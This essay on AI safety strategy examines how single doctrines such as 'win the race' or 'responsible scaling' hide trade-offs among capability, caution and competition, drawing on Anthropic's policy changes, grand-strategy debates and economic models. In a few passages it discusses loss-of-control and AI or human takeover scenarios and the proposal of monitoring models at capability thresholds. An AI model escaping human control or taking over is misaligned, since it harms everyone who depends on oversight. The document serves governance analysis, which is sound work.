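# Single organising doctrines in AI safety strategy and the trade-offs they conceal

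## What an organising doctrine is and how it can hide a trade-off

An organising doctrine is a single stated idea that an institution uses to try to guide many people's decisions towards a common end. Governments and companies have organised much of their artificial intelligence policy around such ideas, such as winning the race, deterring rivals, scaling responsibly and pacing the frontier. A doctrine can help people who never meet coordinate, but it can also hide a conflict between the goals it serves, so that nobody deals with the conflict until those goals clash in practice.

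Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced such a conflict. From 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this promise. In February 2026 the company dropped the unconditional form of the promise because it could lose its leading position if it waited for safeguards while rivals continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

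Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents.

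Any such policy involves trade-offs among three goals: capability (more powerful AI and the benefits it brings), caution (a lower risk of serious harm), and competition (a position no worse than that of rivals). The word "responsible" stayed on the cover of Anthropic's policy throughout, while the balance among these goals shifted. The company's original promise put caution first, and the revision gave competition more weight. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) then reported that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

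### What counts as a doctrine

Soldiers have thought about doctrine the longest. Clingendael (2008), the Dutch institute of international relations, defines it as "what we believe about the best way to do things", which joins a belief to a rule for acting on it. In a 1915 passage reprinted in Navy Warfare Development Command's *Doctrine* (2001), the American naval officer Knox explained that doctrine lets the subordinate commanders of a large force act promptly and in harmony, as their chief intends, without referring each decision upward. NATO's definition, which Wells cites, adds that doctrine is authoritative but requires judgement in application. Trade-offs arise from this need for judgement. A captain who cannot ask his superiors may have to choose between two aims that the doctrine commends equally, and another captain may choose differently.

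In the study of foreign policy, *Beyond the buzzword* (Silove, 2018) found that "grand strategy" covers three separate concepts. As Aalto University summarises them for students, they are a detailed plan that leaders draw up, a principle that people consciously hold and use to guide decisions, and a pattern in what a state does. An organising doctrine is the second of these.

An organising doctrine differs from a goal, which names an end but leaves the route open. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* shows how open the route can be. The company's core belief is that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control, and it gives this belief as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes. A doctrine also differs from a metric, which is only a measurement. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity,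 a score of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests to set capability thresholds, but nobody can decide from the score alone whether to stop.

"Whoever wins AI wins" is a slogan. President Trump said it in answer to a reporter in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. It conveys what is at stake but gives officials nothing to apply. A detailed plan gives them much more to apply, but many of its details could be wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, sets out a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up, with supplements on verification and covert projects. A doctrine has few details that could be wrong, so it survives surprises better than a plan, but it also commits its holders to less. A slogan can become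 a doctrine, as "win the race" does once agencies start basing decisions on it.

### Predictions that go by the same name

Some writers also use "doctrine" to mean a forecast. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), sorts expert opinion into three such doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority, because AI that automates AI research would widen even a small lead until no rival could close it. According to the extinction doctrine, AI will also advance quickly, but humanity will probably lose control of it and either go extinct or lose power over its own future. The replacement doctrine is a forecast of less drastic change, in which AI takes over many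 human tasks while states and economies keep their basic shape.

The dominance and extinction doctrines differ largely on one question of fact, whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues concede that the boundaries between doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge between them.

A forecast becomes a rule for action once somebody adds a goal. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine a rule they call AGI Racing, under which a state, usually the United States, should speed up its own work to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field). They find that the rule rests on four assumptions: such AI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive advantage; national security and prosperity depend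 on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or is likely to. The dominance forecast supports at most the first two. Somebody who accepts the forecast but doubts that the other side is racing could sensibly prefer to negotiate.

Rival doctrines have the same structure. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND, Chessen (2026) examines seven archetypal strategies for superintelligence, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions. A dispute over doctrine that looks like a disagreement about values may therefore be about facts. For example, an official who favours "safety first" and one who favours "win first" might rank every outcome identically and disagree only about how hard advanced AI will be to control.

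### When one goal has to give way

A trade-off is a situation in which getting more of one goal means accepting less of another. On a chart of capability against caution, a curve runs through the best combinations a developer can reach with the people, time and knowledge it has. Economists call this curve a Pareto frontier. A developer inside the curve is wasting some of its resources. For example, its safety testers might wait two weeks for computers while other computers in the building sit idle. Giving the testers the idle computers would make the release both safer and sooner. A developer on the curve has no such improvements left, so another week of testing delays the release by a week.

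*SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, turns the exchange into a number. It divides the gain in quality up to cycle c by the drift away from alignment over the same cycles:

(Q_c − Q_0) / GDI_c

Here Q_0 is the starting quality, Q_c the quality at cycle c, and GDI_c the accumulated drift. A high ratio means the system gained a lot of capability relative to its drift, but if it is already on the curve, any further gain in quality brings more drift.

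*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues that for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, there is another that achieves even more of it unsafely. Part of this follows from logic, because safety restricts what an agent may do, and lifting a restriction can never lower the best attainable result. But lifting it may not raise that result either, and the post presents the stronger claim that it almost always would as probable, without a proof. The argument also doesn't show how much capability an agent must give up to be safe.

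The curve can also move. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do, rather than being fixed. A better safeguard pushes the curve outwards and allows more of both safety and capability. People can claim in good faith that the two go together because they often do for a developer inside the curve, or while the curve is moving. Anthropic reports that it put its current tier of safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but this early success is weak evidence about harder stages to come. Anthropic itself says that higher tiers might prove impossible without collective action.

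### The capability frontier and the safety range

In an essay on the alignment problem, the problem of building advanced AI without losing control of it, Carlsmith offers a toy model that places AI capability on a single line. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range runs up to the most powerful AI it could build or use safely. (This "frontier" is a point on the line and is unrelated to the curve above.) The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates its edge, and capability restraint is the ability to stop short of that edge.

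Carlsmith admits that capability has many dimensions and safety comes in degrees, so where the edge falls depends on a standard someone has to choose, such as a given probability of failure. Two developers with the same model and test results could therefore put the edge in different places.

Adding a second developer introduces competition to a model that otherwise contains only capability and caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a full stop to maximum speed. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The shared frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities, and its distance above a safety threshold measures how far the leader's capability has outpaced safety.

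Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the leader pauses in a set-up like this. The leader is at 10, the follower at 8 and the safety threshold at 9. Each month, the follower gains one point and safety research raises the threshold by half a point. After two months, both firms and the threshold are at 10. After four months, the follower is at 12 and the threshold is at 11. If the leader had kept racing at the follower's speed, the frontier would be at 14, three points over the threshold instead of one. The pause therefore reduced the danger, but the leader lost its lead.

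Now suppose the follower is also worse at safety, with a limit two points below the leader's. Whether or not the leader pauses, the follower is three points past its own limit after four months, and the largest overshoot in the industry is the same. Anthropic's case for loosening its promise depends on rivals being careless in this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the other companies, so a reader cannot check it by studying Anthropic.

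Position in a race seems to affect how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Real developers may behave differently from players in a stylised game, but if the pattern carries over, whichever developer is behind will be the least cautious.

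### Denial, ambiguity and displacement

A doctrine conceals a trade-off in one of three ways, and none of them requires bad faith.

A doctrine's backers can hide a trade-off by denying it, maintaining that the goals coincide and that the careful company will also be the one that wins. The "race to the top", Anthropic's idea that AI companies can compete on safety, tends towards this denial. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, then concludes that the risks now call for more prudence than that, including a slower pace. However, the same passage mentions an attempt to put caution over speed and prudence over profit. By ranking the goals, Amodei acknowledges that they can conflict.

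Ambiguity can hide a trade-off because each party reads the doctrine's key word its own way. A specialist in biased hiring software and a specialist in bioweapons can both endorse "safety first" while wanting different things done. "AI safety" is unusually prone to this because researchers dispute what the term covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, including those related to bias and privacy. They argue that many researchers in practice use a narrower definition, treating the field as concerned with catastrophic risk from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering.

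Others define safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm, not deliberate attack, and notes that influential international reports use the word for the full range of risks from advanced AI. Participants at an American workshop could not agree on a single concise definition, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025); some meant the state of the system, some its resistance to adversaries, and some the people who deal with it. When budgets are short, funding one kind of safety often takes money from another, and a doctrine of "safety" that doesn't define the term further leaves that choice to whoever spends the money.

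In displacement, the conflict moves into an exception or a later decision. Anthropic's competitor clause, for example, makes its duties depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

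The older promise also involved displacement. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, points out that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, yet people easily came away thinking the commitments were unconditional. The exception was in the text, but the headline made it easy to miss.

### The collision test

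One question brings all three forms into the open: *when the goals collide, can someone applying the doctrine tell from it which goal gives way, who decides, and on what evidence?*

Anthropic's current policy does fairly well on the second part. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions and makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and the board must approve changes to it. On the first part, the answer depends on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. The policy puts caution ahead of capability while the company has a significant lead. It also requires delay when all the relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other cases, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. The weakness is in the evidence, because Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough to tell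 which case it is in.

OpenAI's statement is almost the opposite. It says bluntly that OpenAI would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it. OpenAI also reports that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", which is some sign that it is serious about this ranking. As evidence, it proposes perplexity together with other evaluations and, at the first threshold, proof that people can still monitor the models. It leaves the decision about how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence to "society".

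## The argument for having one doctrine

Doctrines often leave open which goal gives way, yet governments and companies keep adopting them. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Many people have to act without constantly consulting one another.
2. A shared idea lets each of them predict what the others will do.
3. It tells them what to drop as well as what to do.
4. Outsiders can check a public doctrine, so breaking it has a cost.
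5. Broad wording can hold together people who disagree about the reasons.

Each premise is plausible on its own, but broad wording is hard to check and rarely makes clear what to drop. Foreign policy scholars have discussed many of the same issues in debates about grand strategy, and their examples are more concrete than most of those in AI policy.

### Acting without constant consultation

Suppose United States Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, receives a request to support Saudi Arabia in the war in Yemen. Agreeing would reassure an ally but might deepen a humanitarian disaster. In *Foreign Policy Needs a Road Map*, Gavin and Steinberg (2020) ask how the command's officers could decide without a grand strategy, and why a democracy should leave the decision to them.

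Gavin and Steinberg were answering *The End of Grand Strategy*, in which the political scientists Drezner, Krebs and Schweller argued that Washington should give more authority to commanders, envoys and regional experts. In a rejoinder, the three add that White House strategy documents typically avoid setting clear priorities among competing goals. If they are right, an officer could read the whole document and still not know what to do about Yemen. Officers would still need guidance, but only a doctrine that ranks its goals would provide it.

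Even when leaders set a clear ranking, their organisation may not follow it. Betts (2000), in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, answers ten objections to the idea that strategy can work at all. Two of them are friction, the tendency of plans to break down in execution, and goal displacement, in which an organisation's own habits and interests replace the purpose its leaders set. For example, an AI company might adopt a doctrine of careful release but keep promoting the managers who ship fastest. Betts thinks strategy is possible but the chances of carrying out any particular one are weak at best.

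### Predicting what others will do

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two of them had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option people converge on because each expects the others to expect it.

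A doctrine can help organisations coordinate without first consulting each other. If a government's known policy is "no release before outside testing", a testing institute can hire examiners and a developer can allow time for testing in its schedule before the two have spoken.

People converge on a focal point because it stands out, though, and an option can stand out without being any good, just as noon was no better than one o'clock. Focal points also work best when nobody much minds which option wins. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that players usually coordinated on the conspicuously labelled option when both stood to earn the same amount, but often failed to when their payoffs differed even slightly.

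Rival AI developers differ by much more than that. A rule that freezes everyone's current position suits the leader far better than it suits the company in second place. Players in such experiments usually can't negotiate, but companies can, so the result doesn't rule out agreement between them. But it suggests that a slogan alone will coordinate the staff of one company much more easily than it will coordinate competitors.

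### Deciding what to drop

Richard Rumelt, a scholar of business strategy, divides a strategy into three parts in *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011): a diagnosis of the problem, a guiding policy for dealing with it, and a set of coherent actions. The guiding policy is the part closest to a doctrine. It rules out many actions without fully specifying which to take.

Rumelt's best-known example is Apple in 1997. Steve Jobs returned to a company close to bankruptcy and cut its fifteen desktop models to one. Each of the other fourteen presumably had customers and someone inside Apple who would defend it. A goal like "make excellent computers" would not have given anyone a reason to cancel them.

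But cutting options early is wise only if the leader knows which ones are worthless. In *Emergent Strategy and Grand Strategy*, Popescu (2017) studied eight American administrations, from Truman's to Obama's, and argued that presidents often did better by learning from mistakes and adapting than by following a long-term design. He calls this emergent strategy. On this view, a president who had dropped every option outside the original plan would have had fewer ways to adapt.

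The evidence for emergent strategy is weaker than the idea. Kirss, in *Does Grand Strategy Matter?*, accepts the argument as a whole but finds three problems with it:

- Supporters of grand strategy also allow for some adaptation, so it is hard to say which approach a given president was following.
- Success is hard to judge and has many other causes, such as domestic politics and the balance of power. Popescu counts Truman as an improviser, but nobody knows what a planned Truman policy would have looked like or whether it would have turned out differently.
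- Popescu relies heavily on official strategy documents, which often had little direct effect on operations.

Both camps can claim Franklin Roosevelt as an example. Gavin and Steinberg credit him with a clear long-term strategy, while their opponents prefer the historian Warren Kimball's picture of him as a juggler. Both could well be right if Roosevelt kept the same goals while constantly changing how he pursued them.

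Adaptation has its own preconditions. The National Interest's *It's Too Soon For America To Kill Its Grand Strategy* credits the success of containment, the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, to a mix of planning and adaptation. It points out that emergent strategy depends on learning from mistakes and changing course, which polarised politics makes very hard. Popescu has since moved towards the planners. His *No Peer Rivals* (2025) argues for an American grand strategy against China and Russia, which Vicik (2026), in *Book Review*, describes as a bold, offensive realist approach. The two books are not entirely inconsistent, since planning may be more useful in a long contest with known rivals than in a run of surprises.

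### What forecasting shows about big ideas

A diagnosis usually contains a forecast, and there is good evidence that people devoted to one big idea forecast badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock presented this evidence in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly two decades, he collected about 28,000 forecasts (82,361 if each probability assigned to a possible outcome counts separately) from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living.

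Tetlock used a questionnaire to place forecasters on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and revise them readily. He then scored their accuracy on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

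The foxes did better on both measures. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that hedgehogs did slightly worse than random guessing and foxes modestly better. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own specialism. Simple extrapolation from past trends, however, generally did as well as the foxes or better.

There is reason to distrust a doctrine whose author explains everything with one theory. The Nation makes a related complaint about Yale University's teachers of grand strategy, that constant pressure to think in those terms might lead them to construct the threats they want to meet. Similarly, an official who believes every technology is a race will probably come to see some rival as racing.

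The study can't show that organisations do better without a doctrine. Tetlock scored individuals on events that they mostly didn't control, and he didn't test whether people who share an idea act together more effectively. Good forecasters can still fail to coordinate. For example, ten foxes who must meet at one of two stations might each correctly believe there is a 60% chance that the north station will be less crowded. If they act on their separate hunches, six might go north and four south. A hedgehog who always says "north" would get them all to the same station.

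An institution might let people who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, choose and review its doctrine, and still state the doctrine simply enough for everyone else to follow. Tetlock's data don't test this arrangement, but they don't count against it.

### Making a promise costly to break

Congress requires each American administration to prepare a National Security Strategy. Gavin and Steinberg explain that a stated strategy lets legislators assess what a president hopes to achieve and how, and gives the public something to debate.

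Whether publication also restrains the institution depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that outsiders notice a breach, c the cost they can then impose, and g what the institution gains by breaking its word. If nothing else holds it back, it will keep the promise only when

p × c > g

Publishing the doctrine makes a breach more likely to be noticed, but only if the wording is specific enough for an outsider to recognise one. "We will not release a model until an outside body has tested it" raises the chance of detection a good deal, while "We will develop AI responsibly" leaves it close to zero. Publication doesn't change the gain from breaking the doctrine, which can grow quickly when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic had published its promise to wait for safeguards, but it still dropped the unconditional form, and journalists noticed.

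A published text may also be a poor guide to conduct. According to Kirss, the National Security Strategy mainly influences what the armed forces buy and has less effect on how they plan operations. A senator comparing one year's document with the next could miss most of what had changed in the field.

### Agreeing on actions without agreeing on reasons

In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how judges who disagree about the foundations of law can still decide cases together. They reach what he called incompletely theorised agreements, accepting a particular result, and perhaps a modest principle that covers it, without settling the deeper theory. Outside the courts, two people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because they believe humans have duties to nature and the other because the species might yield a medicine.

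Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They saw AI policy researchers as divided between those concerned with near-term problems, such as biased decisions, and those concerned with the long-term effects of much more capable systems. They proposed that the two groups keep their separate outlooks but cooperate on selected policies that both have reason to want. One candidate was protecting the integrity of public debate, which could be supported both by people worried about manipulated elections and by people who think a misinformed society would handle advanced AI badly.

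Sunstein also described the opposite kind of agreement, in which people endorse an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. The drafters of a constitution may all favour equality but have quite different laws in mind. Many AI doctrines are abstract principles of this kind. People can accept "safety first" as a reason for acting without agreeing on what a developer must do before a release. A rule requiring outside tests specifies that action, and people can support it for different reasons.

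Rumelt uses Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, to show how this can go wrong. In early 1992 its leaders disagreed about the company's future. One wanted to concentrate on building computers, another on solving customers' problems, and a third on designing chips. The chief executive pressed them to reach a consensus, and they settled on a statement that committed the company to high-quality products and services and to leadership in data processing. None of them had to give anything up, and the company still had no direction. Betts addresses a similar objection about war, that politicians split between using massive force and using none tend to settle on half measures that achieve neither side's purpose.

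Groups that support the same action for different reasons can stop agreeing when circumstances change. Suppose two groups support a pause in AI development, one because it fears losing control of AI and the other because it fears mass unemployment. A breakthrough in controlling AI would satisfy the first group but leave the second as worried as before.

### Calls for one AI safety plan

AI safety researchers have no agreed plan for the whole field, and some of them want one. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan?* says a good plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why?" Participants don't all need to do the same thing, but their work should be complementary and have an overarching direction. *What's the short timeline plan?* argues that existing proposals for powerful AI arriving soon are inadequate to the stakes, though it acknowledges that their writers never intended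 them as full plans.

Supporters of a central plan worry most about work that nobody is doing. If researchers invented a reliable way to control advanced AI, somebody would still have to get every developer to use it. Technical researchers may assume that policy specialists are working on this, and policy specialists may be busy with export controls. A visible plan, even an otherwise poor one, would expose the gap and might attract money and people to fill it.

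If all developers follow one doctrine, they may all make the same mistake, and how bad that would be depends on what it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five developers and any safety method has a 20% chance of failing. If all five use the same method and it fails for all or none, the chance of any failure is 20%. If they use five independent methods, the chance that at least one fails rises to 67%, but the chance that all five fail falls to about 0.03%. A shared method is therefore safer if a single failure would be catastrophic, while independent methods are safer if one developer whose method works could rescue the rest. People may disagree about a central plan because they make different assumptions about how disaster would happen.

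Another reply to the planners is that success needs several conditions at once: a technical method that works, developers willing to hold back an unsafe system, and enough coordination that rivals don't pressure them into releasing it. Suppose all three are necessary and each has an independent 60% chance of being met. The chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Raising one condition's chance to 90% increases the chance of success to about 32%. Spreading the same 30 percentage points evenly, so that each condition has a 70% chance, increases it to about 34%.

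The conditions are unlikely to be so separate in practice. An excellent technical method that was cheap and easy to adopt would greatly reduce the need for coordination. Still, the arithmetic is a much stronger argument against any doctrine that puts all effort into one condition than against a shared plan that covers all three.

Some writers prefer a set of useful measures to a plan. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* proposes four interventions, including standards and monitoring, information security, and successful, careful AI projects. It acknowledges that many people think the odds are too poor for such measures and see hope only in something more like a plan.

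Convergence Analysis, a research group, starts from the other end and asks what winning would look like. Its "theory of victory" combines an endgame, in which existential risk from AI is negligible for a very long time, with a plausible strategy for getting there. It discusses three:

- **A moratorium.** International agreement keeps AI below a chosen threshold indefinitely. This would take an unprecedented degree of global coordination.
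- **An "AI Leviathan".** A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses AI, enforces security for everyone. A mistake in its design could lock humanity into a terrible future.
- **Defensive acceleration.** Developers give priority to AI that protects people, so that defence stays ahead of attack. Companies may lack the incentive, and it is hard to predict which uses a technology will turn out to have.

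These theories can conflict. An organisation that helps a government build a Leviathan may be wrecking another's attempt to negotiate a moratorium, perhaps without either having said which theory it holds. Convergence Analysis asks people to make their preferred theory explicit and, when appropriate, public, but doesn't choose between the theories.

Its account of early nuclear policy is a warning against choosing too soon. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to impose disarmament on other countries, through one or two short wars if necessary. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and argued for a federal world government. Both wanted to prevent nuclear catastrophe, but a movement committed to either man's answer would have found it very hard to work for the other's.

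Convergence Analysis suspects that a theory robust to uncertainty would be a set of conditionals, such as one endgame and strategy if alignment is easy and another if it is hard. That is sensible, but each added condition makes the theory harder to remember and less useful as a focal point.

Writers can keep a plan short by specifying who it is for and what situation they face. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* addresses an imaginary responsible developer, "Magma", whose only objective is to minimise risks on the scale of an AI or human takeover. The "Plan C" described in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is for a developer with a lead of one to twelve months and limited resources for safety, and by its own description does not ensure a high degree of safety. Neither plan could serve as a doctrine for the whole field, but each gives its intended user more to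 act on than a general theory would.

### When the argument goes through

The case for one doctrine is strongest when acting alike is worth more than acting on local knowledge. Teams that must connect their software gain a lot from a common standard, even a mediocre one, while teams looking for an unknown flaw in a model probably gain more by searching in different places.

The doctrine's followers also have to want roughly the same outcome, or someone has to be able to compensate or penalise those who would be better off defecting. The doctrine has to specify what they should do, including what they should stop doing, but it can leave the reasons open. Outsiders need to be able to detect a breach and penalise it enough to outweigh the gains.

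The forecast behind the doctrine may be wrong, so the doctrine's authors should also say beforehand what evidence would change their minds and who would then revise it. Otherwise the first revision will probably come during a crisis, when there is the most to gain from breaking the promise.

A single company can meet all of these conditions if its leaders want to, because they can tie pay and promotion to the doctrine and invite outside inspection. Rival companies would need a law or an enforceable agreement to meet them. A research field has nobody who can penalise defectors, so it is unlikely to achieve more than a shared map of the gaps, which people are free to ignore.

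## Why one aim cannot settle conflicts among several

In the 1950s the economist Jan Tinbergen worked out how many separate tools a policymaker needs to reach a given number of goals. He called the goals "targets" (such as a certain level of employment) and the tools a government can set directly "instruments" (such as a tax rate). The policymaker takes the targets as given and solves for the instruments, but Tinbergen pointed out that the targets may contradict one another.

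His rule is that reaching several independent targets generally takes at least as many independent instruments. Suppose there are two targets, y₁ and y₂, and one instrument, x:

y₁ = ax
y₂ = bx

Setting x to get the right y₁ also fixes y₂, which will be right only by luck. A second instrument, z, changes the equations to

y₁ = ax + cz
y₂ = bx + dz

The policymaker can now reach any pair of target values unless ad − bc is zero. This happens when both instruments move the two targets in the same proportion, so they work as a single instrument. Interest rates and government spending come close to this, because both affect jobs and prices mainly by changing total demand.

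Pursuing two targets with one instrument can be worse than giving one of them up. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* models a central bank with a single instrument and finds that adding an employment target to its inflation target generally makes the bank miss both.

### A pause with two targets

An invented example shows how the rule applies to an AI developer. The developer leads its rival by 4 months and can choose only how long to pause, t months. Its safety work will take 6 months, so t must be at least 6. The rival keeps working at full speed, so the developer's lead after the pause is 4 − t months, and t must be at most 4 if the developer is not to fall behind. No value of t meets both conditions. If managers compromise on a 5-month pause, the safety work is unfinished and the developer is a month behind.

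A second instrument, such as an agreement between the two companies or a cut in the rival's supply of chips, could halve the rival's speed. The rival would then gain only 3 months during a 6-month pause, leaving the developer with a 1-month lead. If the rival runs at a fraction s of its full speed, the lead after the pause is 4 − 6s months, so the second instrument has to slow the rival by at least a third to keep the developer from falling behind.

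These targets are ranges, which are easier to hit than exact values. If the safety work took only 3 months, any pause of between 3 and 4 months would meet both targets with one instrument. A 6-month pause would also meet both if the developer started with an 8-month lead. A company could therefore follow a pausing doctrine for years without any conflict, and discover one only when its lead shrank or the safety work grew. Because "pause" names only an instrument, staff who know the doctrine know to pause, but not whether to restart work in month four or stay paused until month six. Anthropic's duty to delay has a similar weakness, because it applies while the company has a significant lead, which is when the two targets are least likely to conflict.

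The rule also assumes that the policymaker knows what each instrument does. Nobody could be sure in advance that the safety work would take 6 months. When effects are uncertain, it makes sense to use more instruments than targets, each in moderation, much as an investor holds several shares.

### Paying for the part that shows

Even if the developer's leaders decide how much safety they want, their staff may deliver something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with a model of an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one.

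In the simplest version, the worker can spend each hour on either of two equally tiring tasks and is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and divides the hours as the employer asks. Once the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, only hours spent on that task earn extra money, so the worker moves every hour to it. If the job is worthless without the other task, any bonus leaves the employer worse off than offering none.

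This is why, on their account, home improvement contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. A homeowner can easily measure lateness but can't measure care or attention to detail. Commercial builders' contracts often reward punctuality because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality.

At an AI company, capability gains show up quickly in test scores and revenue, while safety gains often consist of accidents that don't happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each researcher will happily work 40 hours a week and that the company's benefit equals capability hours times safety hours. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for test scores might raise the working week to 50 hours, all spent on capability, which would reduce the benefit to 50 × 0 = 0.

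Real researchers care about more than bonuses, so the shift would usually be smaller. For such cases Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general condition. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and k the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the worker does some of both tasks, a bonus is worth paying only when

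B₁ > k × B₂

If an extra hour of capability work is worth 3 and an extra hour of safety work is worth 5, a bonus for capability work makes sense when each extra capability hour displaces half a safety hour, because the gain of 3 exceeds the loss of 2.5. It doesn't make sense when each displaces 0.8 of a safety hour, because the loss is then 4. If the two kinds of work help each other, rewarding capability work also brings more safety work.

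One remedy is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI company could give its safety researchers salaries that don't depend on releases. But somebody still has to divide the computers between the teams, and if investors judge that person by revenue, the same problem arises one level up. Another remedy is a constraint, such as a rule against releasing a model before outside tests. The rule removes the option of skipping the tests to save time, and nobody has to measure how much safety they added.

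The evidence for the model comes mostly from ordinary businesses. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm used its own sales staff instead of independent agents. That finding fits the model, but it comes from a setting very different from AI laboratories.

### When competition uses up the safety gains

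Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns about it, yet a few years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses this puzzle to introduce a model of the trade-off between safety and performance by Robert Trager and four co-authors.

The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance of disaster to reach a certain level of performance, and a discovery cuts the risk at that level to 5%. The company could keep the same performance at the lower risk, or it could build a more powerful system until the risk was back at 10%. Drivers who wear seatbelts probably lose only part of the safety benefit by taking more risks, but AI companies may lose all of it because the extra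 performance helps them beat their rivals.

This doesn't happen when companies are already at a performance boundary, where further gains are prohibitively expensive. They can't turn extra safety into speed, so it lowers the risk. Oddly, safety research may therefore do most good among companies that care little about safety, since they have already pushed performance as far as it will go. Somewhat careful companies have been holding back and have room to speed up. For them, a small safety discovery may leave the risk unchanged, while a large one takes them to the boundary and then starts to reduce it.

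A discovery can even raise total risk in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the boundary, which would allow some risk compensation even there.

Growth can erode safety too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write a developer's performance p and safety s as

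p = B × X_p^β
s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the computing power a developer spends on performance and on safety, and s is the odds against it causing a disaster. A and B are constants, while α and β measure how well extra computing power turns into safety and performance, respectively. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. In this model, a high θ means a large "safety tax".

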